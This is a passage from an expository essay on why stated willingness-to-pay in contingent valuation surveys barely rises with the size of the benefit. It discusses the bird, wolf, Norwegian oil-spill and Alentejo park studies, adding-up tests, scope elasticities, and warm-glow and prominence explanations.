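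Schkade and Payne found no significant difference between the groups. Carson related the logarithm of each payment to the number of birds, which reduces the influence of very large answers, and found a significant rise. On the fitted line, a typical payment is about twice as high for 200,000 birds as for 2,000. Carson notes that an interviewer was present and that people had to go slowly, as they would in a good in-person survey.

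These are sensible ways to analyse the data, but Carson chose them after seeing that other methods had found nothing. The sample had fewer than 90 people, so a few different answers could have changed the result. Carson did, however, count the original bird survey as evidence of insensitivity, because trimming its extreme answers produced a significant link between payment and the percentage of birds saved, but the averages still did not rise steadily.

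### Fish, eagles and falcons

Carson, Hanemann and six others then ran a much larger test, funded by NOAA. They describe it in *Was the NOAA Panel Correct about Contingent Valuation?* (Carson, Hanemann and colleagues, 1996) as the first survey to follow the panel's guidelines and include a formal scope test. Neither the team nor NOAA was neutral, because most of the team had worked on the Alaska survey and NOAA wanted the figures for a damage assessment.

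The survey was about DDT and PCBs, two kinds of toxic chemical, in the seabed near Los Angeles. Interviewers visited Californians at home and explained that the chemicals were interfering with the reproduction of local animals. Covering the contaminated sediment would end the problem in five years. Households would pay through a one-time addition to their state income tax.

One sample of 1,857 people heard that the chemicals affected two fish, the white croaker and the kelp bass, and two birds, the bald eagle and the peregrine falcon. Without the plan, these species would take 50 years to recover. A second sample, of 953 people, heard only about the two fish, which would recover without it in 15 years. Each person voted for or against the plan at one price.

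| One-time tax | Voted yes: two fish | Voted yes: two fish and two birds |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 36% | 56% |
| $25 | 25% | 46% |
| $80 | 18% | 33% |
| $140 | 15% | 26% |
| $215 | 11% | 22% |

Support was significantly higher for the larger plan at every price. The team also estimated the average payment cautiously, by crediting each person with the lowest amount consistent with the votes. This came to $34 for the fish and $63 for all four species. Most of each average comes from the people who would accept the highest price. For the larger plan, the 22 per cent who voted yes at $215 account for $48 of the $63.

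This response is far too large to be due to chance. Although neither sample knew about the other version, people who heard about all four species also rated the problem as more serious.

Kahneman and colleagues object that the eagles and falcons alone could explain the result, because adding them to a list of fish changes the animal that comes to mind. People might then have paid as much to help the eagles alone as to help all four species. The survey had no group that heard only about the birds, so it cannot rule this out.

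The recovery time changed as well, and more years of damage is a difference in scope. But when supporters of the larger plan explained their votes, 72 per cent mentioned helping the affected species or their habitat, and only 22 per cent mentioned a faster recovery. This suggests the recovery time mattered less than the animals. The team had run pilot surveys that varied the recovery time and the number of bird species separately, but its 1996 paper gives no results from them.

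An economist could reply that eagles are part of the benefit. People received more and were willing to pay more, which is all that economic theory requires. That is a good defence of the survey as a test of theory, but it doesn't show that people would pay more for 200,000 ducks than for 2,000. Carson distinguishes between adding more of the same thing and adding different things, and counts both as tests of scope, but only the first addresses the puzzle of why willingness to pay barely rises with the number of birds.

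Mullarkey and Bishop (1999), in *Sensitivity to Scope*, kept the place and the species the same. They surveyed Wisconsin residents by post about rerouting a highway to spare 110 acres of wetlands. They told one group, but not the other, that new wetlands elsewhere would replace some of what the road destroyed. By the strictest measure, the first group would pay an average of $14 and the second $21, a significant difference. This suggests that even a postal survey with only about 120 people in each group can pass a scope test. However, the groups differed in whether any of the loss would be replaced, which people can understand without judging a number.

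Carson and colleagues also repeated the Alaska survey in 1993 with new households. Their cautious estimate of the average payment was $52.81, compared with $52.80 two years earlier. Random guesses would not produce such stable estimates, though attitudes towards oil spills might. Letting people vote on paper and put their ballots in a sealed box made no significant difference, which counts against the idea that they were trying to please the interviewer.

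### When the extra amount is worth little

Suppose that a survey is sound and payments still barely rise. Carson and Robert Mitchell worked out what economic theory predicts for goods that sit inside one another, as rescue equipment sits inside disaster preparedness in the Vancouver survey. They assume that people want more of each good as their income rises, and that the goods are substitutes. The theory then predicts that:

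- people will pay no more for a good late in a list than at the start of one
- they will pay at least as much for a package as for any part of it, whether the same people value both or separate groups value one each

The words "at least" allow payments to stay flat. The theory requires them to rise only if people would still gain something from the part when they already have the rest of the package, and it doesn't specify by how much.

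Suppose a household would pay $40 for one of the two lakes and $43 for both. Under the adding-up test, it values the second lake at only $3 once it has paid for the first. A defender of the survey has to explain why the second lake is worth so little to that household.

The household has less money after paying for the first lake, but this explains almost none of the fall in the second lake's value from $40 to $3. A payment of $40 is 0.08 per cent of an income of $50,000. Even if willingness to pay rises in proportion to income, the payment lowers the value of the second lake by only about three cents. Alan Randall and John Hoehn have suggested that the relevant budget is much smaller, because most household spending is fixed in the short run. If the household has only $200 a year to spare for such causes, the $40 takes a fifth of it, and the value of the second lake falls to $32, which is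 still far above $3.

Most of the fall must therefore come from substitution, meaning that one clean lake makes a second less valuable. Flores argued that large substitution effects should be normal for public goods, because people cannot choose the quantity as they do in a shop. Sometimes people are also close to having enough. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, cite a study in which people would pay $0.72 a hectare for the first five hectares of giant panda habitat, but almost nothing for an additional hectare once there were 200. They also cite a proof by Amiran and Hagen that consistent preferences can produce an arbitrarily small response to scope. This can happen when there is a limit to what a person would give up for any amount of the good.

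So a flat response can be rational, but anyone who explains it this way also has to accept what it implies for policy. Kahneman wrote of his Ontario survey that people would pay almost as much "for any one region as for all Ontario together". If that is because one region is nearly enough for them, the province could clean the lakes in any one small region, leave the rest polluted and still provide most of the benefit. Taken literally, the bird survey's averages of $80 and $88 mean that a rule that prevented one death in a hundred would provide nine-tenths of the benefit of a rule that prevented them all.

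Some people may really be nearly as satisfied with a partial cleanup as with a full one, but it is hard to believe this of most people who care about lakes or birds. The surveys didn't include a question about it. Researchers could describe both cleanups to the same people and ask whether the partial one would leave them nearly as satisfied.

### Doubting the larger project

People may also value a larger project more but be less sure that it will work. Suppose a household thinks that saving half of a region's farms is worth $50 and that saving all of them is worth $70. It is 90 per cent sure that the smaller plan would succeed, but only 60 per cent sure of the larger one. If it multiplies each value by the chance of success, it will offer $45 for half the farms and $42 for all of them.

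Something like this seems to have happened in Kentucky, where Richard Ready asked people about preserving different shares of the state's horse farms. They valued saving all the farms less than saving 75 per cent of them. Ready thought they found the complete plan implausible, and Carson agrees. Carson sees the same flaw in Exxon's oil-spill survey, where the stated rate of success was lower for large spills than for small ones.

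People can also assume that the smaller project will achieve more than the researcher intends. Carson imagines a survey about a habitat that shelters five endangered species. One group hears that buying the land will protect all five, and another hears that it will protect two. Members of the second group may reason that buying the land will protect the other three as well, and so offer as much as the first group.

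Better explanations can reduce such misunderstandings, but they do not always work. Carson, Flores and Meade accept that insensitivity to scope is a serious problem in surveys about small changes in health risks, because people find low probabilities hard to understand. A defender of surveys who accepts that people struggle with one chance in 100,000 should not be surprised if they also struggle with 20,000 ducks out of 8.5 million.

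### Three hundred wolves or eight hundred

Sometimes people won't pay more for a larger amount because they don't want the extra. In a study of Mono Lake in California, people valued three successive rises in the water level. They valued the second rise more than the first, but cared little for the third, which would have toppled many of the lake's famous limestone towers and displaced some species.

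Heberlein and colleagues looked for similar reasons in their Wisconsin study, in which average offers were almost the same for 300 wolves and 800. Each of the 617 property owners valued both numbers, in separate telephone interviews, so the researchers could compare each person's two offers. Forty-two per cent would pay nothing for either number. Others offered more for one number than the other. One person who offered $200 for 300 wolves and $100 for 800 thought the larger number might cause problems for both wolves and people. Another offered $30 for 300 and $75 for 800 because more wolves would give a better chance of seeing or hearing them.

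The person who preferred 800 wolves behaved as economists expect but admitted knowing very little about wolves, while the people who preferred 300 had thought about what would happen. The researchers therefore concluded that passing a scope test is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid answer, and that it would be better to compare surveys with what people actually pay.

Their other results give the defence less support. Average offers to protect water quality rose with the number of lakes, but only 41 per cent of people offered more for the larger group. One person who offered $100 for each group explained that this was the most the family would ever give to such a programme. People reason this way about donations, and it closely resembles Kahneman and Ritov's contribution model. A survey can therefore pass the scope test on average even when most respondents offer no more for the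 larger benefit.

People also offered more to protect biodiversity in their own two counties ($173) than in all of northern Wisconsin ($125). Heberlein and colleagues attribute this to people caring most about the place where they live. But the larger area included their two counties, and the questionnaire showed this on a map. Local attachment can explain why the rest of the north added nothing, but not why including it reduced the value. Perhaps people expected the money to be spread too thinly, or perhaps they overlooked that one area contained the other. Only the first explanation would defend their answers.

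Dislike of the larger amount can't explain the bird survey either. Eight hundred wolves may frighten people or provoke a political reaction, but few shoppers in Atlanta would have thought 200,000 ducks were too many to save.

### Oil spills in Arctic Norway

Lopes and Kipperberg collected 13 explanations for insensitivity to scope from the literature, including diminishing value, small samples, vague descriptions and warm glow. With so many, a defender of surveys can explain away almost any failure to respond to scope. Unless researchers test these explanations, they are open to the complaint that Harrison made about moral satisfaction. Lopes and Kipperberg tested ten of the 13 on their own data.

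Their survey concerned the Lofoten islands, off the coast of Arctic Norway. In April 2013, 1,400 members of an online panel read about an oil spill that was certain to happen within ten years unless the government took new measures. Each person saw one of four sizes of spill, with a table of the seabirds and seals it would kill and the kilometres of coast it would foul. They then voted on an annual tax increase to prevent it.

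| | Small | Medium | Large | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average household payment, in Norwegian kroner | 1,086 | 1,418 | 1,639 | 1,869 |

At 2020 exchange rates, the payments range from about $116 to $200. They rise with each increase in spill size, but only the difference between the smallest and largest spills is clearly significant. The scope elasticity between these two is 0.27, so doubling the length of fouled coast would raise the average payment by about a fifth.

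The elasticity changed a good deal when the authors analysed the data in other ways:

| Analysis | Scope elasticity, smallest to largest spill |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 0.27 |
| Allowing for how likely people thought the spill was | 0.41 |
| Allowing for charitable reasons for voting yes | 0.38 |
| Allowing for previous visits to the area | 0.22 |
| Using a method that assumes less about the spread of payments | 0.08 |

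The largest improvement supports Carson's point about doubt. The survey described the spill as certain, but people made their own estimates of its likelihood, and payments rose more steeply once the authors allowed for these estimates. However, people gave the estimates after voting, so some may have called a spill likely because they had just agreed to pay to prevent it.

Most of the other adjustments made little difference or reduced the elasticity. The last row of the table is the most worrying. On that estimate, people would pay 1,141 kroner to prevent the smallest spill and 1,327 to prevent the largest, and the payments do not rise at every step. The difference is still statistically significant, but the elasticity is less than a third of the main estimate, even though both estimates use the same votes.

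The analysis had also excluded a quarter of respondents because of the reasons they gave, such as distrust of how the government would spend the money. Putting them back weakened the response to scope. Lopes and Kipperberg conclude that failing a statistical test does not by itself make a study invalid. Their results support that, but also show that passing one can depend on decisions made after the survey.

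### The Amazon by headset and on video

Chung (2025) tried to help people grasp the size of a project by showing it to them. The 246 participants, mostly students, came to a laboratory at the London School of Economics. Some explored the Amazon rainforest for nine minutes through a virtual-reality headset, in a room heated to 32°C that smelled of rain on soil. The others watched the same material on a tablet. Both versions ended with a satellite view that zoomed to fit the area each of two conservation programmes would protect.

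Participants who used the headset would pay an average of £7.20 to protect 20 per cent of the forest and £12.76 to protect 50 per cent. Those who watched the video would pay £6.27 and £10.49. The scope elasticities were almost identical, at 0.59 and 0.58, so the heat, the scent and the headset did not measurably increase sensitivity to the area protected. Half of the participants made real donations to the conservation charity WWF. These donations were about a fifth as large as the hypothetical ones, but they also rose with the area.

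These elasticities are about twice as high as the main estimate from Norway, for a good that few of the participants will ever use. But the experiment cannot show that pictures helped, because nobody in it read an ordinary written description. Each person also valued both programmes, whereas each Norwegian saw only one size of spill. Kahneman had objected to tests of this kind in the 1980s, and critics have since argued that people who name two sums try to make them consistent. In reply, Carson cites Mono Lake, where people valued three water levels and were not simply willing to pay more for more water. The Amazon programmes offered no such check, because the larger one had no drawbacks. A participant who had learned nothing from the film could still have named a higher sum for 50 per cent than for 20.

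## Do payments rise enough?

With enough respondents, a survey could show that people will pay more to save 200,000 birds than to save 2,000, even if the difference is only a dollar. The survey would pass a scope test, but its answers would vary too little with the number of birds to help anyone decide how much to spend on nets. The NOAA panel had asked for adequate responsiveness, which requires more than a detectable rise. In a 1994 addendum, which Lopes and Kipperberg quote, the panel members warned that any purely statistical definition of sensitivity "depends (foolishly) on the sample size". They wanted to know whether answers were "implausibly unresponsive" to the amount of damage.

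Counting how many surveys pass or fail doesn't settle whether payments rise enough, and the counts are less reliable than they look. The economist John Whitehead, who defends the survey method, once submitted a paper showing which analyses of his data found a response to scope and which did not. Whitehead (2024) recalls in *They doth protest too much, methinks* that a referee called this "nonsense". The editor agreed, so the published paper contained only one analysis, which found a response to scope. Critics of the method later counted the study as a pass in their review.

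### The adding-up test

The critics prefer a stricter standard. Write W(A) for the most a household would pay for one part of a programme, and W(B after A) for the most it would pay for the rest once it has the first part and has paid for it. Then

W(A and B) = W(A) + W(B after A)

This follows from the definition of willingness to pay. A household that pays W(A) and receives A is exactly as well off as before. If it then pays W(B after A) and receives B, it is still exactly as well off. It now has both parts and has paid both sums, so the total must be the most it would pay for both. This doesn't assume that the second part is worth as much as the first, so diminishing value can't excuse answers that fail to add up.

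In the two-lake example, people would pay $40 to clean North Lake alone and $43 to clean both. The adding-up test needs another group, who are told that the government will clean North Lake anyway and bill each household $40 for it. They then say what they would pay to have South Lake cleaned too. If they say $3, the answers are consistent, and a second lake really is worth little to people who already have one. If they say $35, the answers are inconsistent, because the parts add up to $75 but people would pay only $43 for both lakes together.

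People may answer as if they still had the $40, since a survey never collects it, but this would explain only a few cents of the $32 gap, because $40 is such a small share of a household's income that paying it hardly changes the value of the second lake.

Peter Diamond illustrated the test in 1996 with two real surveys on cleaning up the Upper Clark Fork River basin in Montana, one for a partial cleanup and one for a complete cleanup. He proposed a third survey, which would describe the partial cleanup, with its costs, as already decided and ask what people would pay to complete it. The average answer to this survey plus the average for the partial cleanup should be "almost exactly the same" as the average for the complete one. Whitehead (2017) quotes the passage in full in *A Comment on "An Adding Up Test on Contingent Valuations"*, which criticises an attempt to carry out the idea.

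### A cleaner river in four parts

William Desvousges, of the bird survey, made that attempt in 2015 with Kristy Mathews and the economist Kenneth Train. They began with a survey that David Chapman and colleagues had run for the State of Oklahoma in a lawsuit over pollution of the Illinois River system and Tenkiller Lake. Interviewers had asked separate groups about two versions of a cleanup. In 2012 Desvousges, Mathews and Train had argued that the two groups' averages implied an inadequate value for the remaining part of the cleanup. In *On the adequacy of scope test results*, Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) answered that the critics had misread the two versions. They argued that the adequacy standard can't be applied to this survey, or to the vast majority of others, because the necessary data are missing.

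In the 2015 survey, online volunteers voted for or against one of five programmes at a price between $10 and $405. One programme was the whole improvement, and the other four were successive parts of it. The researchers estimated average willingness to pay cautiously, counting nothing above $405. The average was $201 for the whole improvement, while the averages for the four parts added up to $610.

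The amounts people offered for the four parts separately added up to three times what they offered for all four together. The ratio would have been one if their answers had been consistent, and four if they had offered the same amount for one part as for all four. On average, they offered about three-quarters as much for one part as for the whole.

Income can't explain the $409 gap either. Actually paying $610 would make a household with an income of $50,000 about 1.2 per cent poorer. If willingness to pay moves in proportion to income, that would lower the total for the parts by only about $7.

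Whitehead's strongest objection is to the quality of the data. Only 172 people voted on the whole programme, and 61 per cent of them said yes at $45 but 69 per cent at $80, which suggests that some were not paying attention to the price. With data this ragged the averages depend heavily on the method, so he tried others:

| Method | Whole | Sum of the four parts | Gap larger than chance would explain? |
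|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious average (the 2015 method) | $201 | $610 | Yes |
| Average from a linear model, negative values allowed | about $250 | about $420 | No |
| Average from the same model, positive values only | $434 | $1,114 | Yes |
| Median from a model using the logarithm of the price | about $200 | $359 | No |

In every row, the payments for the parts add up to more than the payment for the whole, so the dispute is over whether chance could explain the difference. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2020), in *Reply to Whitehead*, reject both passing results. The first depends on a model in which the average person would have to be paid to accept one of the four parts, though Whitehead thinks some people may see a cleanup as a wasteful intrusion on business. The second adds up four medians, which need not equal the median of the sum. Their own simulation put the median of the sum at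 $4,904.

Whitehead has since conceded a different error, which was to judge whether two estimates differed by checking whether their margins of error overlapped. He maintains that the survey passes. By his recalculation, the median for the whole programme could lie anywhere from $54 to $9,558, a range that includes $4,904. But that range is too wide to show that the answers add up. The sample was too weak for a firm verdict by this method.

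The two sides also disagree about what respondents read. Whitehead says the survey asked about each part as if it stood alone, so substitution alone could make the parts add up to more than the whole. He therefore thinks the survey would fail only if the parts added up to less than the whole. Desvousges and colleagues say the questionnaire described the earlier parts as already provided, which a reader could check. They add that completely flat answers would pass Whitehead's version of the test. That objection is hard to answer, since a survey would pass if people offered $100 for each part and $100 for the whole.

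Desvousges and colleagues reply that such data irregularities are typical of the method, and found votes rising with the price in 12 of 15 datasets from Whitehead's own papers. This reply damages the method more than it helps their survey. BP, the company responsible for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, funded their work, and Whitehead was a consultant to the State of Florida on damage from the same spill. The survey is evidence that payments don't add up, but it is one small study, and the same result from a careful study would be stronger evidence.

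### Coffee and pizza

Jerry Hausman and Richard Carson took opposite sides on this question in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2012. In *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless*, Hausman treated stated payments that barely rise with the size of the benefit as a sign that the method is flawed. He also rejected limited income as an explanation, arguing that a household's budget "does not bind very tightly" on sums of this size.

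Carson replied that experience had disproved the claim that flat answers are unavoidable. He cited the Los Angeles survey of fish and birds, and one on Australia's Kakadu Conservation Zone in which people would pay almost twice as much for the larger of two programmes. Michael Hanemann had also repeated the bird survey in a shopping mall, telling one group that 1 per cent of the bird population was affected and another that 10 per cent was. Payments differed significantly and by a sizeable amount. This is good evidence that the percentages in the original survey hid the scale of the loss, since the shoppers responded once the percentages differed clearly. But whether payments rose enough in these surveys depends on how much the benefit grew, because doubled payments are a strong response to a doubled benefit and a weak one to a tenfold increase.

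Kahneman and colleagues suspect that the Los Angeles survey would have failed an adding-up test. They think people value a mixed list at little more than its most valued member, which here would be one of the birds. Levav informally repeated the survey, using ratings of importance instead of dollars, and the results broadly fitted this view. People make a similar error when they estimate numbers. When asked how many students study either of two named subjects, they give a figure barely higher than their estimate for the more popular subject.

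Carson accepts that the adding-up test is "logically correct given its assumptions", but objects that respondents have to imagine they have already received one part and paid for it. He also cites an experiment by Ian Bateman and colleagues in which students failed the test when valuing coffee and pizza, goods they knew very well. Bishop and Boyle (2021), in *On Adding-Up as a Validity Criterion for Stated-Preference Studies*, also accept the theory but see practical problems in using it to judge surveys. They come from different sides of the dispute, since Bishop worked on the Oklahoma survey and Boyle on the bird survey.

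The pizza result makes it harder to blame failures on unfamiliar goods, but it doesn't make survey values any more useful. A government weighing the cost of a cleanup needs a figure that doesn't depend on how someone divided up the programme. Carson advises describing the complete package whenever the policy is a package. That helps when the government has settled on a single policy, but less when it has yet to choose how many ponds to cover.

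### Three elasticities

Few surveys have the extra groups that an adding-up test needs. Calculating the scope elasticity takes only two benefit sizes and the payment for each, and Kahneman and colleagues report enough to do this for three further studies. The last column gives the percentage by which payment would rise if the benefit doubled. By the adding-up rule, this is also the value of the second half of a benefit as a percentage of the value of the first half.

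| What people would pay for | Scale ratio | Payment ratio | Scope elasticity | Rise in payment for a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk of death from chlorinated water | about 600 | 4.0 ($3.78 to $15.23) | 0.22 | 16% |
| Fewer non-fatal road injuries in the UK | 3 | 1.29 | 0.23 | 17% |
| Protecting 57 wilderness areas instead of one | 57 | 1.28 | 0.06 | 4% |

The same calculation that gave an elasticity of about 0.02 for the bird survey gives 1.39 ÷ 6.4 ≈ 0.22 for chlorinated water.

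The water study that Carson and Mitchell described in 1995 is the clearest example of payments that rise, but by too little. Payments rose fourfold, which looks like sensitivity to scope, but people would pay 150 times less per unit of risk for the large reduction than for the small one. Diminishing value is a poor explanation, because cutting a one-in-a-million chance of death a second time protects a person about as much as the first cut did. A proportional payment for the large reduction would have been about $2,300. Budget limits would lower that a little, but not to $15.

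People did pay more, so the study doesn't show that they ignored the numbers, and defenders of surveys already accept that small probabilities confuse people. The larger risk also looks odd, because 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people would be roughly a quarter of all deaths in the United States. If respondents saw that figure, some may not have believed it. If it is only an error in the unit that affects both risks, the elasticity doesn't change.

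The road-injury study by Michael Jones-Lee and colleagues avoids tiny probabilities and huge ratios. Preventing three times as many injuries is easy to understand, and it is hard to see why the additional ones should be worth so much less than the first. But the study tested only a ratio of three, so it can't show what would happen at ten or a hundred. We also can't tell from the elasticity whether people missed the difference or doubted that the larger programme would work.

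McFadden and Leonard's wilderness figure shows the weakest response to scale and is the hardest to interpret. Someone who mainly wants some wilderness to survive may be nearly content with one area. The ratio of 57 also treats all the areas as equal in size. In the survey by Diamond, Hausman and two colleagues, one large area held about a tenth of the land in all 57. If McFadden and Leonard's single area was as large, the scale ratio is 10 and the elasticity 0.11. The averages of $29 and $79 in the survey by Diamond's team give 0.44, so two surveys on much the same subject lead to very different conclusions.

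### How high is high enough?

In 2016, Whitehead proposed using the elasticity to judge whether a response is plausible. According to Lopes and Kipperberg, he accepts any elasticity reliably above zero, while Burrows and colleagues suggest a minimum of 0.2 or 0.5. Whitehead calls the 0.2 cutoff questionable. Desvousges and colleagues object that, instead of deciding whether the response is large enough, researchers would then have to decide whether the elasticity is large enough.

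They are right, but the new question is easier to think about. At an elasticity of 0.2, the second half of a benefit is worth 15 per cent as much as the first half, and at 0.5 it is worth 41 per cent. The 15 per cent figure might be believable for wilderness but isn't for a person's own risk of death, so the water study can pass the 0.2 threshold and still be implausible. Requiring only an elasticity reliably above zero is a very weak test, because whether a study passes would again depend on its sample size, which the NOAA panel complained about.

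The results also depend on the formula. Lopes and Kipperberg divide the changes in payment and quantity by the midpoints between the smaller and larger values. For small changes this gives almost the same result as logarithms, but for large ones the result is much higher. The water study's figure is 0.60 on the midpoint formula, above even the 0.5 threshold. The main Norwegian estimate of 0.27 also uses that formula, so it isn't comparable with the figures in the table, and it overstates how much doubling the length of fouled coast would add to payments. Averaged over all six pairs of spill sizes, the Norwegian figure is 0.18, just below the lower threshold.

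### A ceiling on what people would pay

Carson suggested in 2012 that it was time to "listen with an open mind" when people's answers imply that more of a good doesn't matter to them. A 2010 proof by Amiran and Hagen gives that suggestion a theoretical basis. They argue that when people have a ceiling on what they would give up, ordinary economic preferences are consistent with any elasticity between 0 and 1, however close to 0.

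An invented formula shows how well this can fit. Suppose that a household's willingness to pay to save Q birds is

W(Q) = $90 × Q ÷ (Q + 250)

The payment approaches $90 but never reaches it, and it is already half that amount at 250 birds. The formula gives $80 for 2,000 birds, $89 for 20,000 and just under $90 for 200,000. The bird survey's averages for the same numbers were $80, $78 and $88. A consistent household with this ceiling would therefore have given nearly the same answers as someone who never noticed the number of birds.

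This explanation implies that saving 250 birds out of 8.5 million provides half of all the value that any rescue could provide, which is a strange preference for someone who cares about birds. Kahneman and colleagues add that in several studies, reminding people of substitutes or of what they already had made little difference to their answers, although such reminders should matter if people are close to having enough. Someone could still have this preference, and averages for three large numbers of birds can't rule it out.

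Asking about still larger numbers would not help, because both explanations predict flat answers there. The two come apart when people already have part of the benefit, or when the benefit is very small. A survey could assign people at random to four groups and describe the birds to all of them in the same way:

| What the group would pay for | If people have a ceiling | If people neglect the number |
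|---|---|---|
| Saving 2,000 birds | $80 | about $80 |
| Saving 200,000 birds | $90 | about $80 |
| Saving another 198,000 birds, when a programme costing the household $80 already saves 2,000 | $10 | about $80 |
| Saving 20 birds | $7 | about $80 |

The third group provides the adding-up test. The predictions for this group differ by $70, so the researchers could probably distinguish them with groups no larger than those in Georgia. The fourth group provides weaker evidence, because even people who usually neglect size may notice that 20 is a small number.

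A low answer from the third group would not prove there is a ceiling. People might also offer little because they felt the first programme had already done enough for birds, or because they resented a second bill. Researchers could reduce how much respondents have to imagine, which worries Carson and Whitehead, by looking for a real cleanup that a government is carrying out in stages. People there would already have the first part and be paying for it.

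## Does moral satisfaction cause the flat response?

Kahneman and Knetsch claimed that people pay similar amounts for small and large causes because both provide about the same moral satisfaction. If they are right, payments should rise more steeply with the size of the benefit among people who don't want that satisfaction, and in situations that can't provide it. The satisfaction ratings in their 1992 paper did not test this prediction.

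### Taking the glow out of the answers

The most direct attempt to answer this question is *Warm Glow and Embedding in Contingent Valuation* (Nunes and Schokkaert, 2001), which analysed 1,678 interviews held in Portugal in September 1997. The interviews were about the Alentejo Natural Park, which covers about 180 miles of the country's south-west coast. One group considered a plan to keep commercial tourism out of the park's wilderness areas, another a plan to keep it out of the recreation areas, and a third a plan to do both. Each person said yes or no to one price and then to a second. The payment would be made once, either as a gift to a trust fund or as a tax.

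People were willing to pay an average of 9,800 escudos (about €49) for the wilderness areas, 7,600 for the recreation areas and 9,300 for both. Diminishing value is a weak explanation for why they would pay no more for both than for the wilderness areas alone, because a beach for visitors is a poor substitute for a wilderness that few people may enter.

The interviewers also asked how strongly people agreed with 26 statements. Nunes and Schokkaert used factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to answer similarly. One group was about enjoying nature in person, another was about the survival of animals the respondent might never see, and the third was about giving. The five main statements about giving included finding it hard to refuse people who beg, and feeling happy with oneself after donating to a national appeal. Nunes and Schokkaert used agreement with these statements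 to give each person a warm-glow score.

People with higher scores would pay more, even after Nunes and Schokkaert allowed for income, age, education and the other two motives. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with a payment about 71 per cent higher for the wilderness areas, 57 per cent higher for the recreation areas and 27 per cent higher for both. Nunes and Schokkaert then estimated what everyone would pay if they had the score of a "Mr. Scrooge" who completely disagreed with all five statements. These "dry" payments were about 2,700 and 3,500 escudos for the single plans and 6,000 for the combined one. The two single-plan payments now added up almost exactly to the combined payment, and the dry payments passed both the scope test and the adding-up test.

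This is what Kahneman and Knetsch would have predicted, but the result depends on the warm-glow score having a much smaller effect on payments for the combined plan than for the other two. In the model, the score changes payments by a percentage, so if it had affected all three plans equally, removing the warm glow would have cut all three payments by about the same proportion. They would have fallen to roughly 4,500 escudos for the wilderness areas, 3,400 for the recreation areas and 4,400 for both, leaving the response as flat as before. When Nunes and Schokkaert tested whether the three effects differed, they found that chance could explain the differences. They concluded that people get the same satisfaction from each escudo, whatever it protects. If so, removing that satisfaction should not have made the answers add up.

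It is also odd that the correction takes an average of 5,300 escudos off the payments for the single plans but only 3,300 off the payment for both. If moral satisfaction had been worth 5,300 in every case, people would have offered 11,300 for the combined plan, more than they offered for either part. The answers could be flat only if protecting more of the park felt less satisfying, and it is hard to see why it would.

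The score may measure more than pleasure in giving. One of the five statements is that the family likes to contribute to good causes "such as the protection of the environment". Someone who cares about wild places would agree with that and pay more for a park, even if giving brought them no pleasure. Offers were, if anything, lower when the survey described the payment as a gift than when it described a tax, although people may have offered less as a gift because they hoped others would pay. Nunes and Schokkaert call the results provisional.

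Torma and Csigéné Nagypál (2025), in *Preferences of construction sector professionals for environmentally friendly energy*, inferred warm glow without measuring it. They asked 104 people in the Hungarian construction industry what they would spend on an environmentally friendly heating system for their home, on solar panels, and on a project combining the two. The separate amounts for heating and solar panels added up to an average of 4.36 million forints (roughly €11,000), while the average for the combined project was 2.51 million. They suggest that the first purchase satisfied people's wish to contribute to a cleaner planet, so they answered the last question more soberly. They also suggest that people may have drawn on different mental accounts for heating and solar panels. The two explanations can't be distinguished using their data.

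A simpler explanation is that people answered the question as it was worded. The third question, as printed, was about "a new, environmentally friendly heating system if it were part of" a larger project with solar panels. Someone who read it literally would have given a price for the heating alone, which should be lower than the price of heating and panels together. The study is therefore weak evidence that there was an embedding effect, and weaker evidence of what caused it.

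### Changing the question

Baron and Greene (1996), in *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, predicted how changing the question would change people's answers under each explanation, then tested these predictions. Their 11 experiments generally contradicted three explanations: that people think they are making a contribution, that they get a warm glow from taking part, and that they have a limited budget for such goods. The 11 included the fair-share experiment, in which fixing the size of the programme did not make payments more sensitive to it.

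An economist would most naturally explain the flat response with limited budgets. Someone with $100 a year to spare for good causes might value 200,000 birds far more than 2,000 and still have only $100 to offer. But a budget doesn't limit how much compensation people would accept for losing something. If the second of two goods is worth less than the first, people should want more than twice as much for losing both as for losing one. In fact they wanted less than twice as much, which counts against both diminishing value and tight budgets. Moral satisfaction doesn't easily explain this result either, because accepting money to give up a good is not an obvious way to feel virtuous.

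Another experiment used two kinds of question about a road safety device. Some asked people the most they would pay each year for one that prevented a type of accident causing either one or ten deaths per million drivers. Others named a sum, $50 or $500, and asked how high the risk would have to be for the device to be worth that much.

Suppose someone would pay $50 to prevent one death per million and $100 to prevent ten. A tenfold rise in the risk prevented only doubles the payment, so if the pattern continued, the risk would have to rise about 2,000-fold before they paid $500. But when people were asked the reverse, to name the risk for a given sum, a tenfold rise in the sum raised the risk they named by no more than tenfold. The two questions implied very different exchange rates between money and safety, which casts doubt on any explanation that treats the answers as real preferences.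 Baron counts the contribution, warm-glow and budget explanations among these.

The third change was to ask for a price per death prevented. People named about the same price per death whether the device would prevent one death per million drivers or ten. Their total payments were therefore roughly proportional to the benefit, the response economists had been looking for. If people were paying for a warm glow, they should have named a lower price per death for the more effective device, because a modest total would already have given them that feeling.

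But on Baron's account, people ignored the number of deaths even when their payments were proportional to it. They turned their sense of how important it is to prevent road deaths into a dollar figure, and gave a similar figure whether the question asked about one death, ten deaths or each of ten deaths. The same habit can therefore produce a flat response or a perfectly proportional one, depending on the wording.

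People judge how much a type of good matters and neglect how much of it is on offer. Baron and Greene call this prominence, and Baron later calls it importance. In a 1979 study, Paul Slovic and two colleagues asked people to rate the seriousness of various kinds of death as a multiple of a standard sum, which was $10,000 for some people and $1,000,000 for others. Both groups gave the same multiples, so the implied value of a death differed a hundredfold.

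In New Zealand, Simon Kemp and a colleague asked people to rate public services costing from NZ$8 million (the national symphony orchestra) to NZ$4,314 million (government retirement income). One group rated each service's total value and another its value per dollar spent. More expensive services tended to get higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.55 for both questions. People apparently rated pensions as better value per dollar than concerts because they thought pensions mattered more.

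This explanation is close to the attitude account, though it doesn't need the image of an oil-soaked bird. It differs from warm glow because the respondent doesn't have to do anything to help. It also implies that people will respond to quantity if they can't easily overlook it. Baron and Greene asked people how much more tax they would pay to prevent a cut in a government programme. Those who chose the percentage cut themselves, within a set range, responded to its size more than those given a percentage by the researchers.

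One experiment supported a different explanation, that people forget about other goods of the same type. It concerned medical insurance for transplants and for expensive cancer treatments:

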